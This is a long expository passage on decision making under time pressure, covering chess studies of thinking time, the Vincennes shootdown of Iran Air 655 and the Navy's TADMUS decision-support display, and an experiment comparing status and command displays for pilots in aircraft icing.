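Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in the way the simulation recommends. Sixteen students at Duke University chose among sets of four gambles, each with the same four possible outcomes but different payoffs of up to $9.99. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden behind boxes on a screen. A box opened only while the student held the cursor over it, so the computer recorded what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Students had 15 seconds for half of the choices and no time limit for the other half. In pilot tests, students without a limit had taken about 50 seconds.

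With 15 seconds, the students opened an average of 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They gave slightly more of their attention to the most likely outcome. They also shifted slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, as elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule require, but this shift was only marginally significant.

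Accuracy, measured here by expected payoff, fell from an average of 0.62 without a time limit to 0.48 with a 15-second limit. Lack of practice explains nearly all of that fall. In the first half of the session, the students scored 0.63 without the limit and 0.33 with it. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without it and 0.63 with it. Within about half an hour, they had learned to choose as well in 15 seconds as they did with unlimited time.

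When ten other students had 25 seconds instead, they worked faster but showed no sign of changing their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people respond to time pressure in stages: they speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and finally switch to a different rule. Two small experiments with different students are weak evidence for a fixed order. The finding about practice is more useful here, because it suggests that people can learn to decide quickly without being taught a rule. But a commander has to think of the options, which the students were shown on a screen.

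### What chess players lose with less time

Chess players do have to find their own candidate moves. Computer engines now play far better than any human and can grade each move, and clocks record how long the player took. A player's Elo rating measures strength based on results. Beginners rate below 1000 and grandmasters above about 2500.

The first evidence favoured intuition. In 1988 Beth Crandall and two of the fireground researchers, Roberta Calderwood and Gary Klein, compared three chess masters with three weaker players in blitz games and in slower games with 90 minutes for 40 moves. The weaker players' moves got worse in blitz, and the masters' moves apparently did not. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, point out that six players is a very small sample and that the grading was suspect. A chess expert graded the moves, and in the slower games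 the grades did not distinguish the masters from players they should have beaten almost every time. Grading that failed to detect such a large difference could also have failed to detect a decline in the masters' play.

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, published in 1996, used the results of Garry Kasparov, a top grandmaster who sometimes played about half a dozen strong opponents at once and so had little time for each move. He performed only slightly below his normal level. Critics cited by Vidulich and Tsang object that the drop in rating, from 2750 to 2646, would have taken the best player in the world to about 60th place. Both descriptions are fair, because Kasparov kept most of his skill when he had less time but lost enough of it that he would not have remained champion at that level.

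Vidulich and Tsang then made a much better comparison, using the 1998 and 1999 tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands, where the same grandmasters played each other in both the main event and a blitz event. They matched 104 pairs of games by 20 players and used a chess engine to compare each move with the best one available. They counted any inferior move as a blunder, however small the difference.

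| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time allowed per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Share of moves that were blunders | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of a blunder, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 players lost more per move in blitz. This is strong evidence that even the best players need time to think, and it makes the 1988 result hard to believe as a general rule. But fast decisions can still be good. The grandmasters had one twenty-fourth of the time in blitz, yet the engine could not improve on 73% of their moves, compared with 80% in the slow games.

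Another large study found that time pressure had less effect. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, it made practically no difference to error rates unless a player had less than ten seconds for a move. The number of bad moves available in the position mattered far more than time pressure, and more than the player's skill. The grandmasters in blitz had only 7.5 seconds, which is below the ten-second threshold, so the two results may be compatible.

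None of this directly tests comparing options. A player who thinks for three minutes mostly imagines sequences of moves and replies, which is closer to mental simulation than to filling in a table of scores. The blitz games show what players lose without time to think ahead, but not that they would gain anything by giving weights to king safety and pawn structure and adding up the results.

### How good the first idea is

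Klein has argued that the first option experienced people consider is usually effective. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) examined this idea in chess, and Jerad Moxley and colleagues returned to it in 2012. They gave players five minutes for each position and had them think aloud, then used a computer to compare the first move each player mentioned with the one they finally chose.

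Vidulich and Tsang report that the final moves were significantly better than the first ones for both the stronger players (with an average rating of 2194) and the weaker ones (1836). The difference was greatest in hard positions. The stronger players seem to have known fairly well when to trust their first move, since they kept it 73% of the time in easy positions and only 22% of the time in hard ones.

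However, the first move mentioned may not have been a snap judgement. *Intuition in chess* notes that players usually study the position before proposing anything, and that this phase averaged 2.3 and 3.1 minutes in two other samples. If Moxley's players did the same, his experiment measures how much further thought adds to an idea already based on a good look at the board, and provides little evidence about recognition in a few seconds.

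In two more recent experiments, players gave their fast choice directly. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), 34 players saw four positions and gave a quick, intuitive move, then any other candidates, then the best of them all. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The players thought of about three moves each and often chose the first. The first move was better on average than the second, and the second better than the third. Time pressure made the weaker groups' choices worse but did not affect the top group, whose ratings averaged 2506.

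Raab and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players. This time the first move was not clearly better than later ones. The players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones, but they were vulnerable under time pressure in tactical positions, where a threat or opportunity needs an immediate response. The two experiments suggest that a first idea deserves special trust only when it comes from someone very good. However, both used the same four positions, and the top group in the earlier experiment had only about ten players.

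Expertise can also produce the wrong first idea. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* used positions that suggest a familiar solution when a better one exists ("Einstellung" is the German word for a mental set). Most players said they had considered the familiar move first. Both experts and novices found it harder to dismiss when it was second-best than when it was a blunder. Two of the eight experts who chose the second-best move wrongly believed that it led to checkmate. The lieutenant at the overpass, who never thought of a rope, may have had similar trouble.

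### Why the faster moves are often the better ones

Larger studies of professional games seem to contradict the blitz figures. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined more than 80,000 moves by players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory. Faster moves were better on average, even after the researchers allowed for the complexity of the position, the gap between the two best moves and the time left on the clock.

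*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, a 2026 updated version by Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, added more than 62,000 moves from rapid games and roughly 74,000 from blitz, according to the news site Silicon Canals. The association between speed and quality remained.

Slow moves are worse because hard positions cause both the long thought and the mistake. The players chose how long to think. When one move soon looks clearly best, a player makes it and is usually right, but when several still look equally good after five minutes, the player keeps thinking and may still get it wrong. The researchers controlled for difficulty as measured by an engine, but a position can be hard for a particular player in ways that an engine doesn't measure. The result is therefore not a reason to think less, despite the headline of Rediff's *Why Less Thinking Time Can Improve Strategic Decisions*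 (2026).

Their data support this reading. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock did better. They explain the pattern with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers uncertain evidence about the options and stops when one is far enough ahead, so a quick decision means that the evidence was clear.

Vidulich and Tsang analysed world championship games in which seven champions had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. For most of the game, the moves that players made in under a minute weakened their positions less than their slower moves did. Just before move 40, with time running out, this reversed and errors on fast moves rose sharply. After move 40, the players received more time, slowed down and made fewer errors. A fast decision is a good sign only when the person could have taken longer.

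Moves made in under a minute, forced and unforced together, had fewer errors than slower moves, but those errors were larger, typically worth more than a pawn. Some of these moves may have taken more thought than their times suggest, since a player can think during the opponent's turn and then reply at once.

The chess results suggest that a fire commander's quick decisions at familiar incidents are probably good, but that quick decisions forced by the fire are probably worse than the same commander could make with more time. Taking more time at a fire has a drawback, though. In the break-even example, the fire changes while the commander thinks, unlike a chess position.

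### The regress of deciding how to decide

Defenders of classical decision theory can accept all this evidence. Time, they reply, is one more cost to count. "Think for another minute" becomes an act like any other, and the agent should choose it when

E[U(best act after thinking)] − U(best act now) > cost of the delay

Here E is the expected value, because the agent doesn't yet know what the thinking will reveal. At the fast fire, three minutes of thought would gain 0.08 and lose 0.12, so the condition is not met and the commander is right to act at once on the 0.80 plan. On this view, the people in the fireground interviews were maximising expected utility once the loss from delay is included.

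Critics answer that working out the two sides of the inequality also takes time. Suppose the commander needs 15 seconds to estimate whether the comparison is worthwhile. At the fast fire, that delay loses 0.01. Deciding whether the estimate justified the loss takes a few more seconds, and so on without end. This regress strengthens Simon's objection that optimal search needs judgements too complex to make, because no amount of skill at calculating would remove it.

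The regress shows that people stop deliberating without having calculated that they stopped at the right point. They still reach decisions, but they can't follow expected utility as a complete procedure, because at least one step has to be decided another way.

Formal models usually deal with this by specifying in advance how the players think. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses games in which both players can prepare during one player's turn while only that player's clock runs. Thinking longer may then help the opponent, and a player may need to attack before the defence is ready. The analysis takes the players' rules for deliberating as given. *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (2021) treats each player as an algorithm, such as a chess engine with one second per move. This is a sensible way to compare players from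 outside, but a player in the middle of a game doesn't have that outside view.

Payne and colleagues ran into the regress in their own simulation. They set the cut-offs beforehand from a pilot run and kept them fixed, because having the computer find the best cut-off for each problem would have taken effort that they would also have had to count.

### Stopping rules learned in advance

Similarly, an experienced commander may learn over many incidents a rule for when to stop thinking, and then apply it without calculating at the scene. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three minutes of comparison improves the plan by 0.08 at an unfamiliar fire and by only 0.01 at a familiar one. The delay reduces the plan's value by 0.12 if the fire is fast and by 0.03 if it is slow.

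| | Fast fire | Slow fire |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | −0.04 | +0.05 |

Comparing options is worthwhile only at a fire that is both unfamiliar and slow. A commander who has learned this needs to recognise which kind of fire it is, which takes very little time. The recognition-primed decision model has its own stopping rule, under which the commander stops looking for actions once one passes mental simulation.

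The best evidence that people learn such rules comes from online chess. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games. For each position, they compared the move an engine selects after a very shallow search with the one it selects after a deep search, and measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the chance of winning. This benefit is zero when both searches give the same move. In one of their examples, thinking is worth a lot because the shallow search favours taking a pawn with the queen, but a deeper search shows that this allows a winning attack.

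Players spent longer on positions where thinking was more beneficial. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, although the difference was modest.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking in advance. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that strong players in online blitz think longest when the two best moves are only about a tenth of a pawn apart. Either move would do, but the players may have to think to discover that. When Russek and colleagues replaced the actual benefit with an estimate that allowed for uncertainty about what thinking would reveal, they predicted players' thinking times better.

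They also measured how much using up time reduces a player's chance of winning, by checking how often players with a given position and amount of time went on to win. The reduction grows steeply with the time used, especially when little is left. A player who took this into account would think longer as the benefit of thinking grew, but each further increase in benefit would add less time, and the real players followed this pattern.

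The result bears on the regress because the researchers do not assume that anyone weighs these costs and benefits consciously. Players can behave roughly as the inequality requires without working it out. Some of the departures look like learned habits. The players responded less to the time left on their own clocks than the best policy would. Even with the same time left, equally good positions and the same benefit from thinking, their thinking times varied with the type of game. The researchers suggest that players may remember typical thinking times for each type and reuse them.

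Learned rules therefore remove the practical difficulty, since nobody needs to decide at the scene how long to spend deciding. People must still decide how much effort to put into learning a rule, which in principle starts the same regress. But they can learn it between emergencies, when a wasted hour does little harm, and use it many times. The students who became accurate at 15 seconds did so in a single session.

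However, they had a steady run of similar problems, and chess players get a result after every game. Serious fires are rare, and a commander often doesn't find out whether another plan would have worked better. Under those conditions, a person can learn to stop looking for options too soon and have no reason to notice. This is similar to the chess positions with a familiar second-best move, where the player stops looking because that move works.

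An analyst who knows how often each situation in a class occurs, and how much harm delay does in each, can still use classical decision theory to calculate which stopping rule does best on average. The theory is much less useful to a commander who doesn't know whether the fire in front of them belongs to that class. Estimating the value of further thought requires some idea of what the thinking might find, which a commander in an unfamiliar situation lacks. The captain in the hot, quiet room could not have estimated that value because he had no idea there was a basement fire to discover.

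## The shooting down of Iran Air 655 and the naval display that followed

A commander who has misread a situation can choose badly no matter how long there is to think. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy responded with a research programme in which researchers used the recognition-primed decision model to design a display for ships' officers.

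The main record of the shooting is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had data tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and weapons. The tapes give the aircraft's position, speed and altitude second by second. Evidence of what the crew said to each other comes mostly from testimony and logs, which are less reliable.

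### Seven minutes

The *Vincennes* had been fighting Iranian gunboats for four minutes when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai. It left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. Its route led almost directly over the ship.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude in feet | Events on the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | – | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
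| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship says it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain holds fire, and the radio warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent reach the captain soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
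| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | It hits the airliner |

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, where the officers were directing the fight.

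Rogers believed an F-14 was descending towards him and picking up speed. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed continuously, flew at about 380 knots and sent a civilian identification code throughout.

### How the crew came to see a fighter

The F-14 label probably came from a signal sent to the wrong area. Aircraft carry a transponder that replies with a code when a ship's equipment interrogates it. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the area his equipment was interrogating stayed near Bandar Abbas instead of moving with the aircraft. Weather conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply he saw, a code that Iranian F-14s had used. The ship's main computers never attached that code to the airliner.

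At 06:51 one officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, and nobody else questioned the label.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, called out updates whenever the internal voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. His console showed the altitude rising. The console of Rogers's air defence adviser also showed it rising, but he passed on the reports without looking at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

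Several of the crew remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the missiles were fired. Fogarty found that it passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Some witnesses may have remembered the aircraft's fall as an earlier dive. That can't explain the reports that reached Rogers before he fired.

### Rival explanations

The Navy's doctors attributed the reported descent to the crew's expectations, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and that an attack was possible over the 4 July weekend. They also remembered the frigate *Stark*, which had held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached a year earlier and was hit. The doctors argued that once the coordinator was sure he was tracking an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

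Expectation alone can't explain the misidentification, because the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft correctly. Two of its crew took it for a regular airline flight. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, no fighter radar and a course that would not bring the aircraft close, decided it was no threat, and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not flying toward his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

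That difference points to stress, which Fogarty thought may have played a major role. Psychologists who testified to Congress agreed, adding that complex technology had made the stress worse. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody measured the crew's stress at the time and the Navy's psychiatrist and physiologist arrived after the formal hearing had closed.

Other evidence suggests that the displays contributed to the mistake. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show changes in altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to check a small numerical read-out, remember the last figure and compare it with the new one. The read-out also showed range, which was falling while altitude rose. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have swapped the two, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. A listener expecting thousands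 of feet would hear "twelve, eleven, ten" as a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended redesigning the displays so that the captain could pick out the crucial information.

The ship's organisation also removed a check. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him and also made him responsible for talking to other ships by radio. A less experienced officer became air defence coordinator and acted largely as a console operator. Fogarty concluded that the petty officer had taken on the role this left unfilled. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the change had deprived the ship of a second look at the reports.

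Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, reanalysed the public record and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft and that stress mattered less than the Navy believed. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then as 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away. It was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner, but it was at 11,900 feet, so that reading would not have suggested a dive to 7,800. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing a number on the data link at the same time, but someone may still have asked for the old number.

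These explanations are compatible. Expectation and stress made a misreading likely, and the displays and the organisation made it hard to catch. In the altitude error, the officers believed each other rather than the machine, which was right. This is the reverse of automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

### Why a comparison of actions would not have saved the airliner

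Rogers had only four options, and he knew them all. He could warn the aircraft, aim fire-control radar at it, wait or fire. He tried the other three before he fired.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, shooting down an airliner is a loss of 100 and letting a fighter attack first is a loss of 50. If the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from firing and 0.9 × 50 = 45 from waiting, so the captain should fire. If the chance is 0.2, the losses are 80 and 10, so he should wait. The answer changes only because the captain's judgement of what the aircraft is has changed. A careful comparison based on the reports Rogers received would have led him to fire.

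Having to state a probability might have made Rogers doubt the reports, as it might have helped General Hod over the Sinai. But the obvious statistics would have misled Rogers. In the month before, US ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners.

Crowe objected, more seriously, that the crew's mistakes didn't decide the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", because it had left a military airfield, was closing on the ship and did not answer. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe says that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. On this view, the problem was that the captain needed evidence of the aircraft's innocence before he could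 hold fire.

Crist disagreed in part, writing that the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers. Rogers's conduct supports both views. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but then waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He was therefore still open to evidence, and a correct altitude could have changed his mind.

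### Matching features and building a story

Research on other naval incidents suggests that officers spend much of their effort on diagnosis. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) examines the decisions that air defence officers on these cruisers make, along with the cues and strategies behind them. Kaempf and Klein published a fuller account with two colleagues in 1996. According to the summary in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), Kaempf's team found 183 decisions in 14 real incidents, and 103 of them (56%) concerned what was happening.

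The other 80 were choices of action, but only 20 of these were meant to settle the incident. The rest were meant to get more information (14), manage resources (22) or put the ship in a better position (24). Officers generated and compared several options in 5% of the 80 cases, an even smaller share than on the fireground in 1985. However, naval officers work under rules of engagement and plans that set out responses in advance, so some of the comparing may have taken place ashore months earlier.

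The officers made about 87% of their diagnoses by feature matching, which is the recognition step of Klein's model. For example, an aircraft flying high along an airway with a civilian code looks like an airliner.

In the remaining 13% of cases, the officers built a story. When facts are incomplete or seem to contradict each other, people link them into a causal account of how they could have come about, making assumptions to fill the gaps. The idea comes from the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors turn trial evidence into a narrative and choose the verdict that matches it. The jurors' confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, how well it fits the verdict and whether another story would explain the evidence equally well.

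On the *Vincennes*, two stories were available:

| Evidence | If it was an attack | If it was an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| It flew towards the ship | The pilot was attacking | The airway passed over the ship |
| Nobody answered the warnings | The pilot was ignoring them | The pilot was busy with air traffic control |
| A military code appeared once | It was an F-14 | Another aircraft had replied |
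| It sent a civilian code | The pilot was in disguise | This was normal |
| The ship detected no fighter radar | The pilot had switched it off | It had none |
| It was 3 to 4 miles off the centre of the airway | It was moving into position | The airway was 20 miles wide |
| It climbed steadily | This is hard to explain | This was normal after take-off |

Nearly all the evidence fits either an airliner or an attacking aircraft, with an assumption or two. The aircraft's climb is the exception and was the best evidence against an attack, although Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The ship's crew reported that it was descending, which suggested an attack.

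Researchers needed to watch officers make mistakes to learn whether diagnosis is where they go wrong. The share of decisions that concerned diagnosis does not show this by itself, because officers might diagnose often and do it well.

### Errors in a simulator

The Office of Naval Research sponsored the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme in response to the *Vincennes* and *Stark* incidents. The two crews had made opposite mistakes, so a display that only made captains slower to fire would not have solved the problem.

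The researchers first recorded how officers performed with existing equipment. The simulated combat information centre had six stations, and the scenarios, set in the Persian Gulf, included many aircraft whose intentions were unclear. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, reported 148 errors from ten pilot sessions. The most common error was losing track of the tactical picture, which happened 33 times. In another 21 cases, nobody acted on information the team had passed along.

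A more controlled study followed with six pairs of officers. In each pair, one played the captain and the other the tactical action officer, who helps the captain run the fight. Navy personnel working with the researchers filled the other four stations. Hutchins and colleagues report an average of 14 tactically significant errors, with a range of 9 to 22. The officers carried out only about half of the actions their rules of engagement required. They forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, or overlooked one that had come close enough to fire at them.

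Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, list two kinds of confusion that resemble those aboard the *Vincennes*. In laboratory scenarios, officers mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. The scenarios were deliberately stressful, so stress may still have contributed, but the results show that experienced officers can make the same mistakes outside combat.

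The researchers traced many of these errors to the limits of memory and attention. An officer checking three or four aircraft a minute had to remember that one had been at 14,000 feet, see that it was now at 10,000, and subtract. The officers also tended to keep their first assessment of an aircraft when new information contradicted it.

### The six modules

The prototype display was meant for the captain and the tactical action officer. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes six modules, which draw on data the ship's systems already collect.

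| Module | What it showed | Error it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | An aircraft's current course, speed, altitude and range, clearly labelled, with the computer's verdict of "threat" or "non-threat" | Missing or misreading a value |
| Track history | A plot of where the aircraft had been, with the range of its weapons and the ship's | Forgetting earlier values and missing a climb, dive or turn |
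| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares marking which features fitted a threat or a non-threat | Judging from too few features |
| Basis for assessment | The evidence for and against a verdict, and the assumptions behind it | Clinging to an early explanation |
| Response manager | Planned actions, when to take each one and which were done | Forgetting a warning or a defensive step |
| Priority list and alerts | The most important contacts, with the latest alert and next action for each | Overlooking a dangerous contact |

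The track history was for decisions that had to be made within seconds or a minute or two. It plotted altitude against distance, so a climbing aircraft left a rising line. An officer could see the change in altitude at a glance without remembering any numbers. The second version of the display also put a small arrow beside the altitude to show whether it was rising, steady or falling.

The basis for assessment supported story building. For each possible verdict on a selected aircraft, it separately listed the supporting evidence, the contrary evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. Iran Air 655's direct course and silence would have been listed as evidence for the verdict "threat", and its civilian code and steady climb as evidence against it. The assumptions might have included that it was carrying a weapon that could hit a ship. Writing an assumption down also helps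 an officer see how to test it, for example by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

The lists were limited because the possible verdicts were fixed in advance and the officer still had to decide how much weight to give each item. The module could also use only data that had reached the computer. On the *Vincennes* that would have been an advantage, because the misleading military code never entered the main system.

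### Where the display suggested actions

Hutchins and colleagues call all six modules status displays, but concede that several also contain elements of a command display. The clearest case is the response manager, which drew a bar for each action in the ship's orders, such as issuing a warning or jamming an enemy's radar. The ends of each bar marked the earliest and latest ranges at which the action would work. A pointer moved along the bars as the aircraft approached, and colours showed which actions the officers had already taken.

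This is closer to a recommendation than to state information, because the module specified an action and prompted the officer to take it, though the officer could refuse. It offered no alternatives, so it was not an option display either. It reminded officers of steps the Navy had already chosen for that type of aircraft, much as recognising a fire brings a typical response to mind. The priority list also gave a next action, and the computer's "threat" label was a judgement as well as a reading of the data.

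The display's emphasis on the situation fits the 1985 hypothesis, but the display also included prompts, and any benefit could have come from them.

### Tests with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the first version with eight teams of expert naval officers in the simulator. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with its usual equipment alone and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. They also trained the teams on both systems and gave them two practice runs. They recorded the teams' actions and conversations, and interviewed the officers afterwards.

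With the display, the teams talked less to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early in the scenario and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three improvements were statistically significant. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the display 66% of the time. In one case, according to Hutchins and colleagues, a captain heard the tactical action officer order a warning, glanced at the track history and saw why without having to ask.

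Fewer questions and earlier identification are what better state information should produce, and both suggest that the officers understood the situation sooner. The extra defensive actions are harder to interpret, because the response manager was meant to prompt them. The researchers did not have the resources to test the modules separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

The experiment also compared the new display only with the old equipment. No team used an option display, so the experiment could not show that state information works better than a list of actions. The officers inevitably knew which system they were using, and the people who evaluated the display had helped design it. With only eight teams, the findings are promising but far from conclusive.

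A larger gap is that the main results do not show whether officers with the display would shoot down fewer airliners, the mistake that started the programme. Hutchins and Kowalski explain that the scenarios had no definite ending and no right or wrong outcome, because real encounters often end with the aircraft flying away. The researchers therefore reasonably scored how teams reached their decisions. A team that takes more defensive actions is better protected against an attack like the one on the *Stark*, but it is not necessarily less likely to repeat the *Vincennes*'s mistake.

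The module for comparison to normal values matched an aircraft's features against typical threats, the strategy officers had used in 87% of their diagnoses. Morrison and colleagues report that officers did not much like the module or use it as intended, and the second version left it out. Officers did appreciate being able to call up detailed sensor data from it without asking a colleague. Perhaps experts who can recognise a pattern themselves want the data and have little use for a machine that does the matching. One unpopular module is weak evidence for that idea, since its layout may have been at fault.

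A display that showed the aircraft's climb as a rising line would have been quicker to read than a column of figures, but someone would still have had to look at it. Rogers was watching the gunboats, and his adviser trusted a spoken report even though he had the correct altitude in front of him.

### From the laboratory to the ships

The programme's last experiment was meant to address teamwork as well as the display. Johnston, Paris and Smith set out the plan in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* in 1999. Eight teams of six would use the display after training in decision making and teamwork, and eight others would use standard simulated equipment without the training. The training taught teams to brief each other before a scenario and to review their own mistakes afterwards, using the display to replay what had happened. Filling all six stations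 with officers under study would reintroduce the kind of faulty report that misled Rogers. But the design changed the display and the training together, so it could not separate their effects without a further group. Five teams had tried the display alone in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure.

By then the display was still a prototype that ran alongside the simulator without exchanging data with it. The programme's papers do not record that the display was installed on any ship. A separate Navy project, however, had adapted the teamwork training for instructors aboard ships.

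## Pilots in icing: a display of the aircraft's state or a recommended action

The Navy's display mixed state information with prompts, so its tests could not show which helped. Around 2000, Nadine Sarter of Ohio State University and a colleague, B. O. Schroeder, separated the two in a research project on aircraft icing. They gave some pilots a display that showed where ice had formed and others a display that told them how to respond. They made both displays wrong some of the time to see what pilots would do with bad information.

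### Why the pilot has to know where the ice is

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the flow over the top breaks away. Ice changes the wing's shape, so it stalls at a shallower angle and a higher speed than the pilot expects. The remedy is to lower the nose. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Understanding the Stall-recovery Procedure for Turboprop Airplanes in Icing Conditions* (2005) explains why this is essential, although pilot training at the time emphasised using engine power to recover without losing height. In one simulator exercise, fewer than half of 40 new airline pilots recovered.

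Ice can make the tail stall too. On most aircraft the tail works like an upside-down wing, pushing down at the back to hold the nose up. If it stalls, it loses that downward push and the nose drops. This usually happens when the pilot lowers the flaps to land, because the flaps turn the air behind the wing downwards, so it meets the tail at a steeper angle. A pilot who responds by pushing the nose down makes the stall worse.

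| | Ice has stalled the wing | Ice has stalled the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sign | The aircraft shakes and may roll by itself | The control column shakes and the nose drops by itself |
| Control column | Push forward | Pull back |
| Flaps | Leave them where they are | Raise them to the previous setting |
| Power | Increase it | Increase it with care or reduce it, depending on the aircraft |

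The signs are less distinct in practice than in the table. Deters, Dimock and Selig, who built simulator scenarios for the same project, associate a sudden roll with wing ice and a sudden nose drop with tail ice. But the nose can also drop in an ordinary wing stall, and a pilot close to the ground may not have enough height to recover from a wrong first response.

Pilots can't rely on looking for the ice either. The icing project surveyed pilots at nine regional airlines, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they mainly detected ice by eye, though the exact share means little because only 6% of the pilots responded. Pilots usually can't see the tail from the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) had warned that ice can build up faster on the tail than on the wing, so a clean wing is little assurance that the tail is clear.

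### The experiment with 27 pilots

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) sets out the project's larger aim of building a system that would measure how ice was changing an aircraft's handling. It cites the crash of a turboprop airliner at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. The airliner's flight recorder was storing 96 measurements, including the aircraft's roll and the position of the control surfaces on its wings. Investigators later used these measurements to work out the cause, but nothing in the cockpit analysed them for the crew in time.

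Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. The baseline group had no aid. The status group saw which part of the aircraft had ice, and the command group saw the recommended response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches on instruments in a simulator that moved and reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time. The researchers also varied when the ice appeared, how familiar the icing condition was and whether the autopilot was on.

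Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display performed worse than those with no aid. The loss was especially large with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The evidence is stronger for the harm from wrong information than for the difference between the displays. Every aided pilot flew with both right and wrong information, so each pilot's performance could be compared across the two conditions. The comparison of displays depends on two groups of nine, so a few unusually good or bad pilots could affect the result.

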